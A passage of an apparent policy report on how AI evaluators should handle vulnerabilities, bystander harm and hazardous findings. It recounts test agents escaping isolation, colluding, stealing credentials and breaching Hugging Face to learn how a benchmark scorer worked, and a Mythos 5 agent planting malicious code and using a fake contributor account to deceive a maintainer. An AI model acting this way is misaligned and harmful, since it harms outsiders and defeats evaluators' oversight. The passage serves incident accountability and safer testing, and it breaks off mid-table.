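A government evaluator may also face pressure to keep a flaw secret because intelligence agencies use unknown flaws to break into the computers of foreign governments, terrorists and criminals. Reporting a flaw to the maintainer ends that use. The United States and the United Kingdom each have a procedure, called an "equities" process, for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it. The name refers to the competing interests, or equities, that several agencies have in the same flaw.

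The US version is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under its 2017 charter, it works as follows:

1. An agency that learns of a new flaw submits it to a secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs much of the country's electronic spying. The agency recommends either disclosing the flaw or keeping it secret.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies, normally within one working day. They have five working days to say whether the flaw affects them and whether they agree.
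3. If they disagree, their specialists try to settle the matter within seven working days.
4. If that fails, an Equities Review Board decides by consensus or, failing that, by majority vote. The intelligence agencies sit on it alongside departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security. An agency that loses can appeal through the National Security Council.
5. If the decision is to disclose, the government aims to tell the maintainer within seven working days. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year.

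The charter has exceptions for sensitive operations and for agreements with partners, and the details are classified. It is also easy to change. A critic quoted in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) called the process "policy not law" and warned that any administration could alter it "with the stroke of a pen". Healey and Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, argue that the government must now change it because AI will uncover many more flaws.

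In the UK, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ runs the Equities Process. The oversight body, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, explains in IPCO's *The Equities Process* that GCHQ may keep a flaw only if doing so has a "clear and overriding national security benefit". Three levels of review apply:

1. The Equities Technical Panel examines the flaw. IPCO lists its members as experts from GCHQ, the other intelligence agencies, the Ministry of Defence and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is GCHQ's defensive arm.
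2. GCHQ's Equity Board considers the case, with people from other departments when it needs them, according to Tech Monitor.
3. The head of the NCSC provides the final review, as Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret* describes.

When GCHQ decides to keep a flaw secret, it reviews the decision within twelve months. ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* reports that Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, said the default was to disclose. Levy said exceptions could be made if there was an overriding intelligence case or if disclosure might make the product's users less secure. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner has overseen the process since 2018, and by law since December 2022. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry group, objects in *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process* that almost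 everyone making the decisions seems to come from the intelligence agencies.

### Are government test findings subject to these processes?

Neither government appears to have said publicly whether flaws found in its AI tests go through these processes. AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States run most of the tests. Both belong to civilian departments but work with security agencies.

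AISI's findings reach "national security partners", according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes AISI specialists working with the NCSC to find and fix flaws in the government's own public code, but this doesn't establish what AISI does with a flaw in somebody else's software. AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, written with the NCSC, is about disclosing ways around a model's safeguards, which is a different problem.

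The question is more pressing because the wording of the UK rules leaves unclear whether the equities process covers a flaw that AISI finds. IPCO defines an equity as a flaw "known to GCHQ". A flaw that only AISI knows about seems to fall outside the process, but if AISI asks the NCSC for help contacting a maintainer, GCHQ knows about it too. *GCHQ and the NCSC publish the UK Equities Process* refers instead to flaws that the intelligence agencies "discover", which might exclude one that AISI found. AISI could settle this by publishing a sentence or two on its policy.

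CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which has a seat on the US review board. Commerce could therefore submit a flaw that CAISI found, but there seems to be no public record that it has done so or that it must. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House executive order from June 2026, gives the NSA a larger role in model testing. It sets up a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability and lets the NSA's director decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order contains no rule for flaws found during this testing.

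The order creates a clearinghouse to check flaws and co-ordinate patches. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, is already operating within the Treasury. But the order also gave the NSA a part in setting it up, so without a published rule, a maintainer can't tell whether a flaw sent there could be kept secret for intelligence use.

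Levy argued that disclosing everything would be naive. If the NCSC were separate from GCHQ, the intelligence agencies would still look for flaws, and the NCSC would have less say in what happened to those flaws. This is a reasonable defence of an equities process for flaws that spies find, but it is much less persuasive for flaws found in a safety test. Developers lend their models to AISI and CAISI voluntarily, and they may stop if their models end up giving intelligence agencies ways into other companies' products. Both governments should commit to reporting these flaws directly to maintainers, and publish how many they find and how long each report takes.

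### When a delay could be justified

Delaying a report to the maintainer is easiest to defend when a release decision depends on the test result. Suppose a developer will decide on Friday whether to release a model to millions of people. An early version has taken over a database server through an unknown flaw, and the evaluator needs four days to find out whether the final version, with its safeguards, can do the same. The test allows internet access because customers will have it. If the maintainer publishes a fix on Tuesday, the model might look up the flaw instead of discovering it. A misleading result could lead the developer to release a dangerous model, which might hurt far more people than four more days of exposure to one flaw.

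But the developer chose Friday and could choose a later date. Postponing the launch costs the developer money, while postponing the report puts the server's users at risk without their agreement. The evaluator could also block the model's access to the pages that contain the fix. The result should rarely depend on a single flaw anyway, since Irregular judges a model's ability across its whole suite, and one task among the 226 in its latest published snapshot makes up less than half a percent. Someone else may also already know about the flaw, as happened with PHP.

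So an evaluator should almost always report first. A short delay would be defensible only under strict conditions:

- Someone outside the test and launch teams approves it in writing, names the decision that depends on the result, and explains why neither an offline test nor a later launch would work.
- It lasts a week at most, and nobody can renew it. In the plan for 200 tasks, all the runs on one program fit within a week.
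- No publicly available model can find the flaw in a reasonable number of attempts, and a stranger can't use it over the internet to take control of a machine.
- The report is ready to send, and goes out immediately if there is any sign of an attack, a leak or another discovery.
- The exploit stays on machines that the evaluator controls, or with a provider that has agreed in writing not to keep it or train on it.
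- The evaluator tells the maintainer afterwards how long it waited and why, and includes the delay in its published results.

The database flaw in the example would fail the third condition if strangers could reach the server over the internet. The evaluator would then have to report it on the first day, even though a release decision is most likely to depend on a flaw that serious.

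## When the test itself harms outsiders

An evaluator that finds a flaw in someone's software mainly owes them a warning. If the model under test attacks that person, the evaluator has caused the danger and owes more than a warning. It has to stop the test, preserve the record of what the model did, notify everyone affected, repair the damage, compensate people for their losses and account for the incident in public. The evaluator has these duties even if it meant no harm, just as a driver who skids on ice into a parked car still has to stop and leave a name.

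Two incidents in July 2026 tested these duties. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In the other, a model that AISI was testing tried to slip malicious code into a real software project.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages anyway, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the platform's data-processing workers, took credentials, and downloaded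 private data and four private code repositories.

The agents were trying to cheat. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

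OpenAI's staff had several warnings before the break-in, and Hugging Face waited a week after it ended to learn who was responsible.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Some agents reach the internet without permission, and others use leaked credentials of Hugging Face users. An OpenAI team notices some forbidden access around this time |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run. They decide that it need not stop |
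| 5–6 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal tool. They take it offline and report a flaw to its maker |
| 7 July | Tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to start stopping the tests |
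| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits its part in public |

Hugging Face detected the attack on its own, using monitoring software that relies partly on language models. By the time it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, changed the stolen credentials and told the police. But it still didn't know whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI found out only because agents had gone on to attack its internal systems, although Hugging Face had found an OpenAI address during its investigation and might eventually have made the connection.

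Hugging Face, the victim, first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. It used an openly available model on its own machines instead. OpenAI had given Hugging Face special access to its security models by 21 July, which was quick, but Hugging Face had already begun reconstructing the attack without them.

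OpenAI (2026) said on 28 July that, in the same incident, the agents had also used leaked credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. It promised to keep notifying the owners of such services, but did not say whether anyone would tell the account holders. They need to know too, because they will keep using a leaked password until someone tells them.

### Did anyone report the unknown flaws?

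The agents used previously unknown flaws in the software of at least two companies. Hugging Face found and fixed its own. The others were in Artifactory, a JFrog tool that OpenAI used to supply its agents with software packages. OpenAI reported one Artifactory flaw on 6 July, before the break-in, and more during its investigation. According to Willison (2026), JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI with reporting eight.

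OpenAI handled disclosure mostly well. On 21 July it said its models had used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, but it didn't name the product. It named JFrog's Artifactory on 28 July, after JFrog had released a fix and published *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026). JFrog had already protected its cloud customers and told those who run their own copies to upgrade.

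JFrog praises OpenAI for reporting the flaws "responsibly and immediately", and for running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. But OpenAI's timeline shows that its agents were exploiting a weakness in Artifactory by 26 May, almost six weeks before the first report to JFrog for which OpenAI gives a date. In the meantime, every other company that ran its own copy of Artifactory could have been exposed to the same weakness.

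### California's claim that the attack was foreseeable

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). Foreseeability is central to the general duty of care that the *Tarasoff* judges restated.

OpenAI can say that nobody had seen hundreds of agents cooperate on an attack before, and that the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. It had tested the isolation beforehand. The leaders who handled the July outage also didn't know the agents had been exchanging messages, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

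But another team at OpenAI had seen the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, and the staff who investigated the alert on 27 June had seen the messages too. The law often treats what employees learn in their jobs as known to the company, so it may not help OpenAI that the knowledge was in a different department. Courts also tend to ask whether someone could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. By 6 July, OpenAI had evidence that agents trained to be persistent, and told to break into software, had taken control of a system they were meant only to download from. An attack on an outsider was then a fairly obvious danger, and OpenAI restarted the tests the next day.

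OpenAI could also have monitored these tests with software it already used elsewhere, which reads models' reasoning for signs of trouble. It says the current version of that software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also accepts that, with hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some early signals. California's argument therefore looks strong for the period after 5 July and weaker for May, when few people had seen the signs and it was less clear what they meant.

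### The fake contributors

AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks, each of which hid a protected piece of data. It let the agents use the internet, partly so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

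The agent aimed its most serious actions at myNetwork, a program for scanning networks. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, it had wrongly concluded that the program's developer was connected with its simulated target. The agent submitted an update to myNetwork containing malicious code. Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas who was looking for projects to help with, publicly warned the maintainer. The agent insisted that the code was harmless and used a second fake account, posing as an engineer in Germany, to support this claim and press the maintainer to accept the update.

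Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess" the warning (Carrier Management, 2026). He then ran the code on an isolated system and confirmed that it was malicious, and the maintainer rejected it. The agent had also emailed the maintainer and another developer, sometimes with malicious files.

Demir, an outsider, raised the alarm by challenging the agent before AISI had stopped the test. AISI's own alert, on 28 July, was about unusual data leaving its systems.

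AISI told GitHub, the site that hosts the project, before making the incident public on 4 August. GitHub helped AISI remove what the agent had left behind and notify users the agent had contacted. SC Media reports that AISI also contacted the maintainer and Demir. Neither AISI's announcement nor SC Media gives the date or wording of those messages, so it is unclear how long the maintainer went on believing that human strangers were behind the attack.

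The wording matters because the maintainer of a small project needs to trust contributors. A useful notice would list every account, message and file that came from the agent, say that an AI system under test produced them, and name someone who can answer questions. Without the list, the maintainer can't tell which other newcomers are real.

### What changed at AISI

AISI no longer allows open internet access by default in its hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). When AISI announced the incident, it said that staff would now have to justify internet access for each test. It also said it was adding software to monitor tests as they run and block forbidden actions, and checks that each task can be solved as intended. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed.

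AISI had never told the agents to leave real people alone. Clearer instructions might help, but AISI's later research suggests that they aren't enough. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reran the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other developers' models behaved similarly. An evaluator therefore can't rely on a model to recognise a bystander and hold back. AISI (2026) now says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

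### The two responses, duty by duty

| Duty | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Began stopping runs about five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July, but had let them continue after the one on 27 June | Ended all runs within an hour of the alert, about three days after the harmful actions began |
| Preserve the record | Saved the compromised tool's storage and files the agents had left elsewhere | Isolated the machines and reviewed all 122 runs |
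| Notify | Told Hugging Face on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended, and was still notifying other services on 28 July | Told GitHub before 4 August, and contacted the maintainer and Demir on dates it has not announced |
| Repair | Reported flaws to JFrog, helped Hugging Face investigate | Removed the agent's material with GitHub's help |
| Compensate | Mentions no payment | Mentions no payment |
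| Account publicly | Statement on 21 July, full report on 26 August | Statement and technical report on 4 August, second investigation on 23 October |

AISI did better than OpenAI at stopping. It had a much smaller test to shut down, but more importantly, it stopped everything at the first alert, while OpenAI's staff let a suspicious run continue in June. OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule that for the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which is right when the people at risk have no say in the decision.

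OpenAI told its main victim within a day of connecting the two events. It went public two days after the alert of 19 July, but 24 days after the alert of 27 June. AISI took a week to go public. Hugging Face had announced the break-in before OpenAI did, so OpenAI could hardly have stayed quiet for long. In both incidents, the people under attack had dealt with the immediate danger before the evaluator contacted them.

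Good records also help an evaluator find victims it doesn't know about. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases where Anthropic's models had entered real systems during tests. The search missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected, but it didn't warn the victim in the January case until about seven months after the incident. If Anthropic had deleted its old logs, it might never have warned that victim.

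Records of the test may contain the victim's passwords and private data. The evaluator should restrict access to these records, give the victim a copy of the relevant part, and agree on a date for deleting the rest. It should also copy whatever the agents left on public sites before removing it, because the victim's investigators may need it.

**Compensation.** Neither evaluator's public account mentions paying anyone. Hugging Face hired outside investigators and had staff working around the clock, and Demir and the maintainer gave up their own time. Under the law, people usually have to pay for accidental harm only if they were careless, but a company doing unusually dangerous work such as blasting has to pay even if it took every precaution. It is unclear whether courts would treat tests of hacking agents the same way. The moral case for compensation is similar, because the evaluator chose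 to run the risk and the victims had no say.

The amounts may be small. If Demir and the maintainer lost 20 hours between them, paying $150 an hour would cost AISI $3,000. A company such as Hugging Face would have a much larger bill, so an evaluator should have insurance or a reserve for outsiders' losses before the test begins. Free access to the evaluator's models is useful, but it doesn't pay the investigators.

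**Public accounting.** OpenAI first said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. It later reported that the alert came six days after the break-in ended and was about OpenAI's own systems. The fuller account is more useful, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing details that now help California's case.

METR's investigation adds independent evidence about what the agents did and why they attacked. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except the general terms of the work. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. The larger limit is that the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's earlier incidents and its own investigation, so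 outsiders have only OpenAI's word on why its staff didn't stop the agents sooner.

Evaluators who disclose incidents can also lose work. Anthropic paused some outside tests of its models' hacking ability after these incidents, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. A pause to improve containment is reasonable, but if developers punish evaluators for admitting mistakes, other evaluators will have a reason to hide theirs. Contracts should therefore require evaluators to report incidents and forbid developers to end the work merely because they received a report.

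### Bystanders in research ethics

Research ethics has detailed rules for protecting participants but much less guidance on bystanders. The Common Rule, the main US regulation for federally funded studies, requires review boards to weigh risks to "subjects", meaning living people whom researchers study by interacting with them or by using private information that identifies them. Boards can raise concerns about other people, but the rule doesn't require them to. It also doesn't generally apply to privately funded research, or to a British government institute testing models in Britain.

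Hugging Face is a company, so its losses would fall outside that definition. The maintainer and Demir are harder to classify. An agent in AISI's test talked to them and AISI then studied the conversations, so they look like subjects, but nobody at AISI had planned to study them. A board that read the plan in advance would have seen a test of software with no people in it.

In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed changes to the maintainers of the Linux kernel to see whether reviewers would catch them. A university board decided that this was not human research, and the researchers argued that they were studying a process rather than individuals. The maintainers were furious when they found out, and one of the most senior banned contributions from the university. The researchers withdrew their paper in 2021. They said they had made sure that none of the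 flawed changes entered the kernel, but they had still deceived the maintainers and taken up their time.

People who join a psychology experiment that involves deception can normally expect an explanation afterwards, and someone who never joined has at least as strong a claim to one. This is another reason for AISI to tell the maintainer exactly which messages came from the agent.

Medical ethicists have given more thought to bystanders when considering studies that deliberately infect volunteers. In 2017, a panel advising US research agencies considered a proposal to infect people with Zika, a virus that can cause severe birth defects. Volunteers could accept the risk for themselves, but they might infect a sexual partner and harm a pregnancy. The panel thought such a study could be justified in principle but should not go ahead yet, partly because of the danger to people outside it.

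An evaluator also can't get consent from everyone a runaway agent might reach. So it has to ask whether the knowledge is worth the risk to them, and whether a safer test would provide it. AISI's agents needed the internet partly to download tools, and a short list of permitted sites would have been enough for that. Full access might still have made the test more realistic, but AISI would have had to show that the extra realism justified exposing strangers to the agents.

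The Menlo Report, the US Department of Homeland Security's 2012 guidance on computer research, comes closer to what evaluators need. It asks researchers to consider everyone a study could harm, including people who aren't its subjects, and to plan how they will limit any harm that occurs. But companies can ignore it because it is only guidance.

Biosafety committees are a better model for reviewing hacking tests than boards that protect participants. Long-standing guidelines from the US National Institutes of Health require institutions that work with engineered microbes to have such a committee, with at least two outside members who represent the surrounding community. The committee checks that the containment suits the hazard. An evaluator could appoint an open-source maintainer and someone who runs security for an online service to a similar committee. They would ask what the model could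 reach if every barrier failed, who would be watching and who would pay for the damage, and they should be able to block the test.

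## Hazards that no software patch removes

When an evaluator reports a software flaw, the maintainer can fix it. If the maintainer is slow, publishing the flaw puts pressure on them and lets users protect themselves. Publishing a design for a poison after 90 days would do neither, because there is no maintainer to pressure and the people it might kill could not use the information to protect themselves.

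When no patch can remove a hazard, the evaluator that found it can't simply follow a disclosure policy written for software. It has to work out what telling someone would achieve and whether doing so would spread the danger.

### Dangerous designs that passed DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order screen orders to catch attempts to buy the genes for a dangerous toxin or virus. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft-led test of the screening software. The team used openly available AI tools to produce about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, and many passed, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The team worked only on computers, so nobody knows how many of the variants would be harmful.

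The team was testing screening software, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, explains in Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* that he deliberately looked for the weakness. The case is still a well-documented example of how to handle a biological hazard that AI has exposed, and an evaluator who found a similar hazard by accident could copy much of the team's approach.

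One screening tool had flagged only about 23% of the variants, according to Ticong (2025) in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. After most of the software makers upgraded their tools, the average was 72%. The team used computer predictions to pick out the variants that mattered most, those more likely to work like the original proteins. The upgraded tools caught 97% of these on average, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier version of the paper. The 23% and 97% figures are not directly comparable, because the first is for a single tool and the second covers only the variants the team picked out.

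The makers of the screening software were in effect the maintainers, and Bruce Wittmann said in a Microsoft podcast that the major tools had a first fix within a week or two. The team had started with a single toxin, so it spent months testing whether the fixes worked for other proteins. In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025), Horvitz says the confidential work took 10 months. The team told more people as more of them could do something useful.

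| When | Who learned of the weakness | What they could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| From late 2023 | Two DNA suppliers, makers of screening software and a few officials | Confirm the weakness and write fixes |
| About July 2024 | The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that now has more than 40 members | Install the fixes |
| December 2024 | Anyone, through a preprint that left out sensitive details | Prepare for similar weaknesses |
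| October 2025 | Anyone, through a fuller paper, and approved researchers, through restricted data | Check the results and build better screening |

A ten-month embargo is long by software standards, but it is easier to defend here because very few people seem to be trying to order dangerous DNA. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA supplier, says in Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025) that his company has referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years. That figure is reassuring but incomplete, because Twist can refer only the orders it notices, and the study was about orders that the software would miss.

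### Deciding what to publish

Wittmann estimates that the team spent between a year and a half and nearly two years deciding what to publish. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) reports that Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, read the first paper at a workshop and advised Horvitz not to distribute it. Later advice conflicted. Some experts wanted everything made public so that people could build defences, while others thought nobody should share such information at all. *Science* rejected the first submission because it was too vague to reproduce.

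Tessa Alexanian, a co-author, says in the podcast that the team compromised by asking, for each item, whether publishing it would make an attack easier than it already was, given that anyone could download the AI tools. As a result, they restored much of what the preprint had left out, but still withheld the variants, the record of which ones the software had caught, and the code.

A researcher who wants this material applies to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, and gives their name, affiliation and purpose. A committee of biosecurity experts decides each application, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes secrecy terms. IBBIS tells rejected applicants why and can release material when the risk has fallen.

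Alexanian works at IBBIS, and Microsoft gave it an endowment to run the scheme, although Michigan Public calls it a third party. These ties might make IBBIS slower to help a researcher who wanted to show that the paper was wrong, but they don't make it likely to let in a dangerous applicant. Evaluators who copy the scheme should choose a gatekeeper with no stake in the study.

Later work suggests that the immediate danger was smaller than the first results implied. *Experimental evaluation of AI-driven protein design risks using safe biological proxies* reports laboratory tests on harmless proteins, which showed that the design tools in common use in early 2024 could not reliably rewrite a protein. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, found that the upgraded screening software is effective against widely used design tools,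 but they expect it to become less so as those tools improve. Screening companies will therefore need further fixes. Ticong notes that some suppliers still don't screen their orders, and even a perfect software fix offers no protection in those cases.

### A warning with no fix

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals is a small US company that uses AI to look for new medicines. A conference on chemical and biological weapons asked it to discuss how people might misuse such software. To prepare, company researchers Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins had their model list toxic molecules. In less than six hours it produced 40,000, including known chemical weapons and many new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

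The researchers didn't refine the list or make any of the molecules, and they kept the new chemical structures private. But they described the experiment at the conference, in a journal and to the White House science office. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presented the work as a "wake-up call" for people who use AI to discover drugs.

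Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist, thought the researchers were right to stop, because once they could demonstrate a potential threat they had an obligation not to push it further. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, doubted that they had demonstrated much, because things that look possible in theory have often failed in practice. She thought it could be premature to regulate drug-discovery models on this evidence. Making the molecules would be the obvious way to settle her doubt, but nobody should do that for the sake of a warning. Harmless substitutes, like the proteins in the laboratory study, may be the best way to get evidence without creating the hazard.

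Nobody outside the company could apply a fix, so the announcement could help only by persuading people to make such models harder to misuse. Urbina's team suggested checking users' credentials and limiting what a model may return. A company that runs a similar model can do this without the list of molecules, once it knows that the misuse is possible and how little effort it took. The public doesn't need the list either, because nobody has made the molecules and there is nothing yet to avoid.

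Would-be poisoners could also learn from the announcement that the idea was worth trying. In the PHP case, a hint was enough for one company to find a flaw overnight. The risk was probably worth taking in 2022, because the researchers couldn't privately contact everyone who had such a model, and many of those people had apparently not thought about misuse. An evaluator who got the same result today would have less reason to announce it, because the general warning is already public.

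### Flaws that several AI models share

Developers can fix a flaw in an AI model, but the evaluator often needs to notify several of them. If an unusual way of phrasing a request gets one model to ignore its safety rules, the same phrasing may work on other companies' models. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, calls such flaws "transferable". It says that many researchers report a flaw to only one developer or don't report it at all, partly because they lack legal protection and don't know whom to tell.

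In 2025, 34 authors proposed a standard report for AI flaws. In it, the researcher states which system they tested and when, how to reproduce the flaw, and which of the developer's policies it violates. For a flaw in a model's answers, the researcher should also state how often it appears, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Even a flaw that appears in only one of every 10,000 conversations would occur about 1,000 times a day on a service with ten million daily conversations.

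The paper also proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to the affected developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies, and set a date for telling the public. An individual evaluator can't reach all of them reliably, because outsiders often don't know which products contain which models. But a central store of unfixed flaws would attract thieves, so the center should send working instructions for exploiting a flaw only to those who can change the model or its safeguards. An app maker, for example, may only need to know which feature to switch off.

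Little of this seems to be in place. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), the team was planning a prototype website for reports in April 2025 and discussing a pilot of the centre with partners. No such centre appears to have become standard since. Legal protection, which the team also wanted, has progressed further through HackerOne's voluntary scheme for good-faith AI research.

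Until a centre exists, an evaluator can do some of its work by trying the same request on other companies' public models, where their terms allow it, and sending each developer a report about its own model. That way, no developer has to learn anything confidential about a competitor. The evaluator's contract must permit these reports, as it must permit reports of flaws in outside software.

Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can publish a safer version but can't change the copies they already have. Keeping the flaw secret could therefore be useful for years, but it offers limited protection because a skilled person with a downloaded model can often remove its safeguards by retraining it.

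### Telling a government what a model can do

A test may also reveal a dangerous ability that doesn't come from any particular flaw in the model. Suppose a model becomes good enough at biology to help an amateur make a weapon. Its developer can delay the release or restrict who uses the model, but other developers may soon have similar models. Governments could use the time before then to prepare.

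*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), which draws on interviews with 66 experts, proposes a system for reporting dual-use AI abilities, meaning those that pose serious risks but may also help with defence. Developers, evaluators and independent researchers would report to a coordinator, ideally inside the US government. The coordinator would pass the important reports to whoever could respond, such as a health agency or the companies that sell DNA.

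In one hypothetical case, a developer discovers partway through training that its model has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure. The coordinator tells CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which verifies the result. The government and the developer can then use the model to strengthen infrastructure before attackers have anything similar.

The system can delay misuse only if malicious people don't know about the ability or can't get a model that has it. In the DNA study, anyone could already download the AI tools, so the team had to rely on keeping the weakness secret.

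The experts agreed that current definitions of a dangerous ability are too vague. Companies worried about liability might report too much and overwhelm the coordinator. Others might report too little if they weren't sure the law would protect them.

The proposal would have built on reporting rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The June 2026 order and the Gold Eagle clearinghouse have since revived parts of the idea for hacking. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report certain serious incidents and to send summaries of some risk assessments to the state. But the United States doesn't appear to have a comparable clearinghouse for what models can do in biology or chemistry. Evaluators who test for such abilities should agree on a government contact beforehand, so that they don't have to email the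 results around to find out who is responsible.

### Personal data and threats to a named person

Test output sometimes includes facts about real people. A model may repeat a home address or a diagnosis from its training data, and an agent with internet access may collect someone's passwords.

Confirming that a model has revealed someone's personal details is more intrusive than reproducing a software crash. Models invent plausible details, so an address may be wrong or belong to somebody else. But if the evaluator looks the person up, it learns more about them and exposes their name to more of its staff. The developer can often check by searching its training data, and it can also block the answer or remove the data before training another model. For this it needs the prompt and the output. The evaluator should then delete its own copy, or restrict access to it if the developer still needs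 help.

Evaluators who find someone's private information in a model should tell that person if he or she can do something useful about it. A person can change a leaked password, for example, and although they can't change an old diagnosis, in some countries they may be able to demand that the developer delete it from the model.

Doctors have long experience with serious findings that patients can do little about. A genetic test can predict Huntington's, a fatal brain disease, decades before symptoms appear, but no treatment can prevent it. Most people who know they are at risk choose not to take the test. Others want the result because it affects their plans for work or children.

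Bad news of this kind may also do less harm than people expect. In a trial published in 2009, researchers told some adult children of Alzheimer's patients whether they carried a gene variant that raises the risk of the disease. Over the following year, those who received their results were no more anxious or depressed on average than those who didn't. But the participants had volunteered for a study of genetic testing and received counselling.

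An evaluator can't easily ask a stranger whether they want to be told about a hazard, because the question would reveal part of the answer. The evaluator should therefore give more weight to whether the person can act on the information than a doctor would. If the person can't act on it, the evaluator should normally tell only the developer, unless the law requires more. EU data law, for example, generally requires an organisation to inform people when a breach of their personal data puts them at high risk.

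Signs that someone is in danger require a faster response. Suppose an evaluator tests a model on real customer conversations from which the developer has removed account names. In one, a man describes where his former partner parks her car and how he plans to hurt her. As in *Tarasoff*, the intended victim is identifiable, and she could stay somewhere else while the police investigate.

The evaluator should first check that the conversation is real, since test sets often include invented ones. It should then phone the developer's safety team, which can identify the account and read enough of the man's other messages to see whether he is writing a novel. If the attack seems imminent or nobody answers promptly, the evaluator should call the police itself. The police need only that conversation and anything that identifies the man or the victim, not thousands of other customers' conversations.

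Evaluators needn't warn the target of a threat that a model wrote because a test asked for one. If a model produces a plan to attack a real politician, for example, nobody in the test intends to carry it out, so telling the politician would cause alarm and achieve nothing. Evaluators should tell the developer that the model complied, but the report can leave out the politician's name.

### Whom to tell, and how much

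An evaluator can settle most of these cases by asking who can reduce the harm, and what is the least they need to know.

| Finding | Who can reduce the harm | The least they need to know |
|---|---|---|
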